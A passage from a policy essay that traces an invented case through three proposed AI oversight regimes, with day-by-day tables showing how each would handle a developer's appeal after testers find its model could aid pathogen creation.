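An invented case shows how much the missing rules matter. A developer submits a model on day 0 and plans to sell access to it from day 30. On day 20, testers conclude that the model would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The developer objects that the testers switched off safeguards that customers can't switch off. In the tables below, "plan" or "bill" marks a step in the proposal, and "assumed" marks anything added to complete the story.

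**In Bayer's body**

| Day | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The rapid-response body meets within hours | Plan |
| 21 | It treats the finding as a breach of the principles and orders the developer to wait | Assumed |
| 22 | The developer appeals | Plan, date assumed |
| 36 | An appeal panel with one vote for each of the four groups splits two against two | Assumed |

Bayer's plan could require three votes either to lift the order or to confirm it. Without three votes, the model stays off the market under the first rule, and the developer can go ahead under the second. The developer might also ignore the order, start selling on day 30 and lose its place on the register. If large customers were free to use unregistered models, the developer might lose little else.

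The developer's home government couldn't veto the order itself, because the plan keeps the veto out of technical enforcement. But the government could still argue that testing models without their safeguards is a new foundational standard, and therefore open to veto. Someone would have to rule on that argument before the appeal could finish, but the plan doesn't specify who.

**In Hassabis's body**

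If the body's tests are still voluntary, the developer can reject the finding and release the model on day 30. It could not do this in the second stage, when a pass is compulsory.

| Day | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The model fails the biological test | Assumed |
| 30 | The developer can't release it in the United States | Plan |
| 35 | The developer appeals to a panel inside the body, as a broker can at FINRA | Assumed |
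| 95 | The panel upholds the finding, and the developer turns to the supervising agency and then a court | Assumed |

Delay now hurts the developer, because the model stays off the American market until it passes testing. This protects the public if the testers are right, but if they are wrong, the developer loses at least 65 days of sales and rivals with seats on the board would benefit. The case assumes those rivals recuse themselves, since the essay has no rule on recusal.

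The outcome of the dispute about safeguards would depend on the test protocol. Developers would help write the early versions, so they might already have settled whether safeguards stay on. The developer needs a pass only for the US market, so it could meanwhile use the model internally or sell it abroad, unless other laws prevented this.

**In a federal agency**

This version assumes that Congress has passed the July FRONTIER Act unchanged, because the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes a procedure for this kind of dispute. Amodei's FAA-style agency might work differently.

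| Day | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A licensed verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Assumed |
| 23 | Deadline for referring the case to the Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
| 25 | The Secretary issues a provisional order that lasts 45 days | Bill, date and decision assumed |
| 30 | The developer asks for an expedited hearing | Bill, date assumed |
| 70 | A final order replaces the provisional one and lasts 90 days | Bill, date and decision assumed |
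| 160 | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding | Bill |

At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order, whereas in Hassabis's second stage the model must pass before it can go on sale. The developer could argue that a model nobody outside the company can use poses no "imminent" risk. If the developer lost, it could go to a federal court in Washington and then appeal. The table assumes that the order stays in force throughout.

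Ignoring the order would cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation that lasted the whole provisional period. A developer might pay that for a valuable enough head start, but wilful violations are also crimes. The order could also cover internal use, unlike a requirement to pass a test before sale.

The process is weakest between days 23 and 30, when the verifier must refer the case but the Secretary may decide not to act, in which case the release goes ahead. The summary describes a way for the developer to challenge an order, but no way for academics and campaigners to challenge a refusal to issue one. Bayer's proposal gives stakeholders in general a right of appeal, so a civil society group might be able to contest a decision to allow the model's release, if the final rules allowed appeals against clearances.
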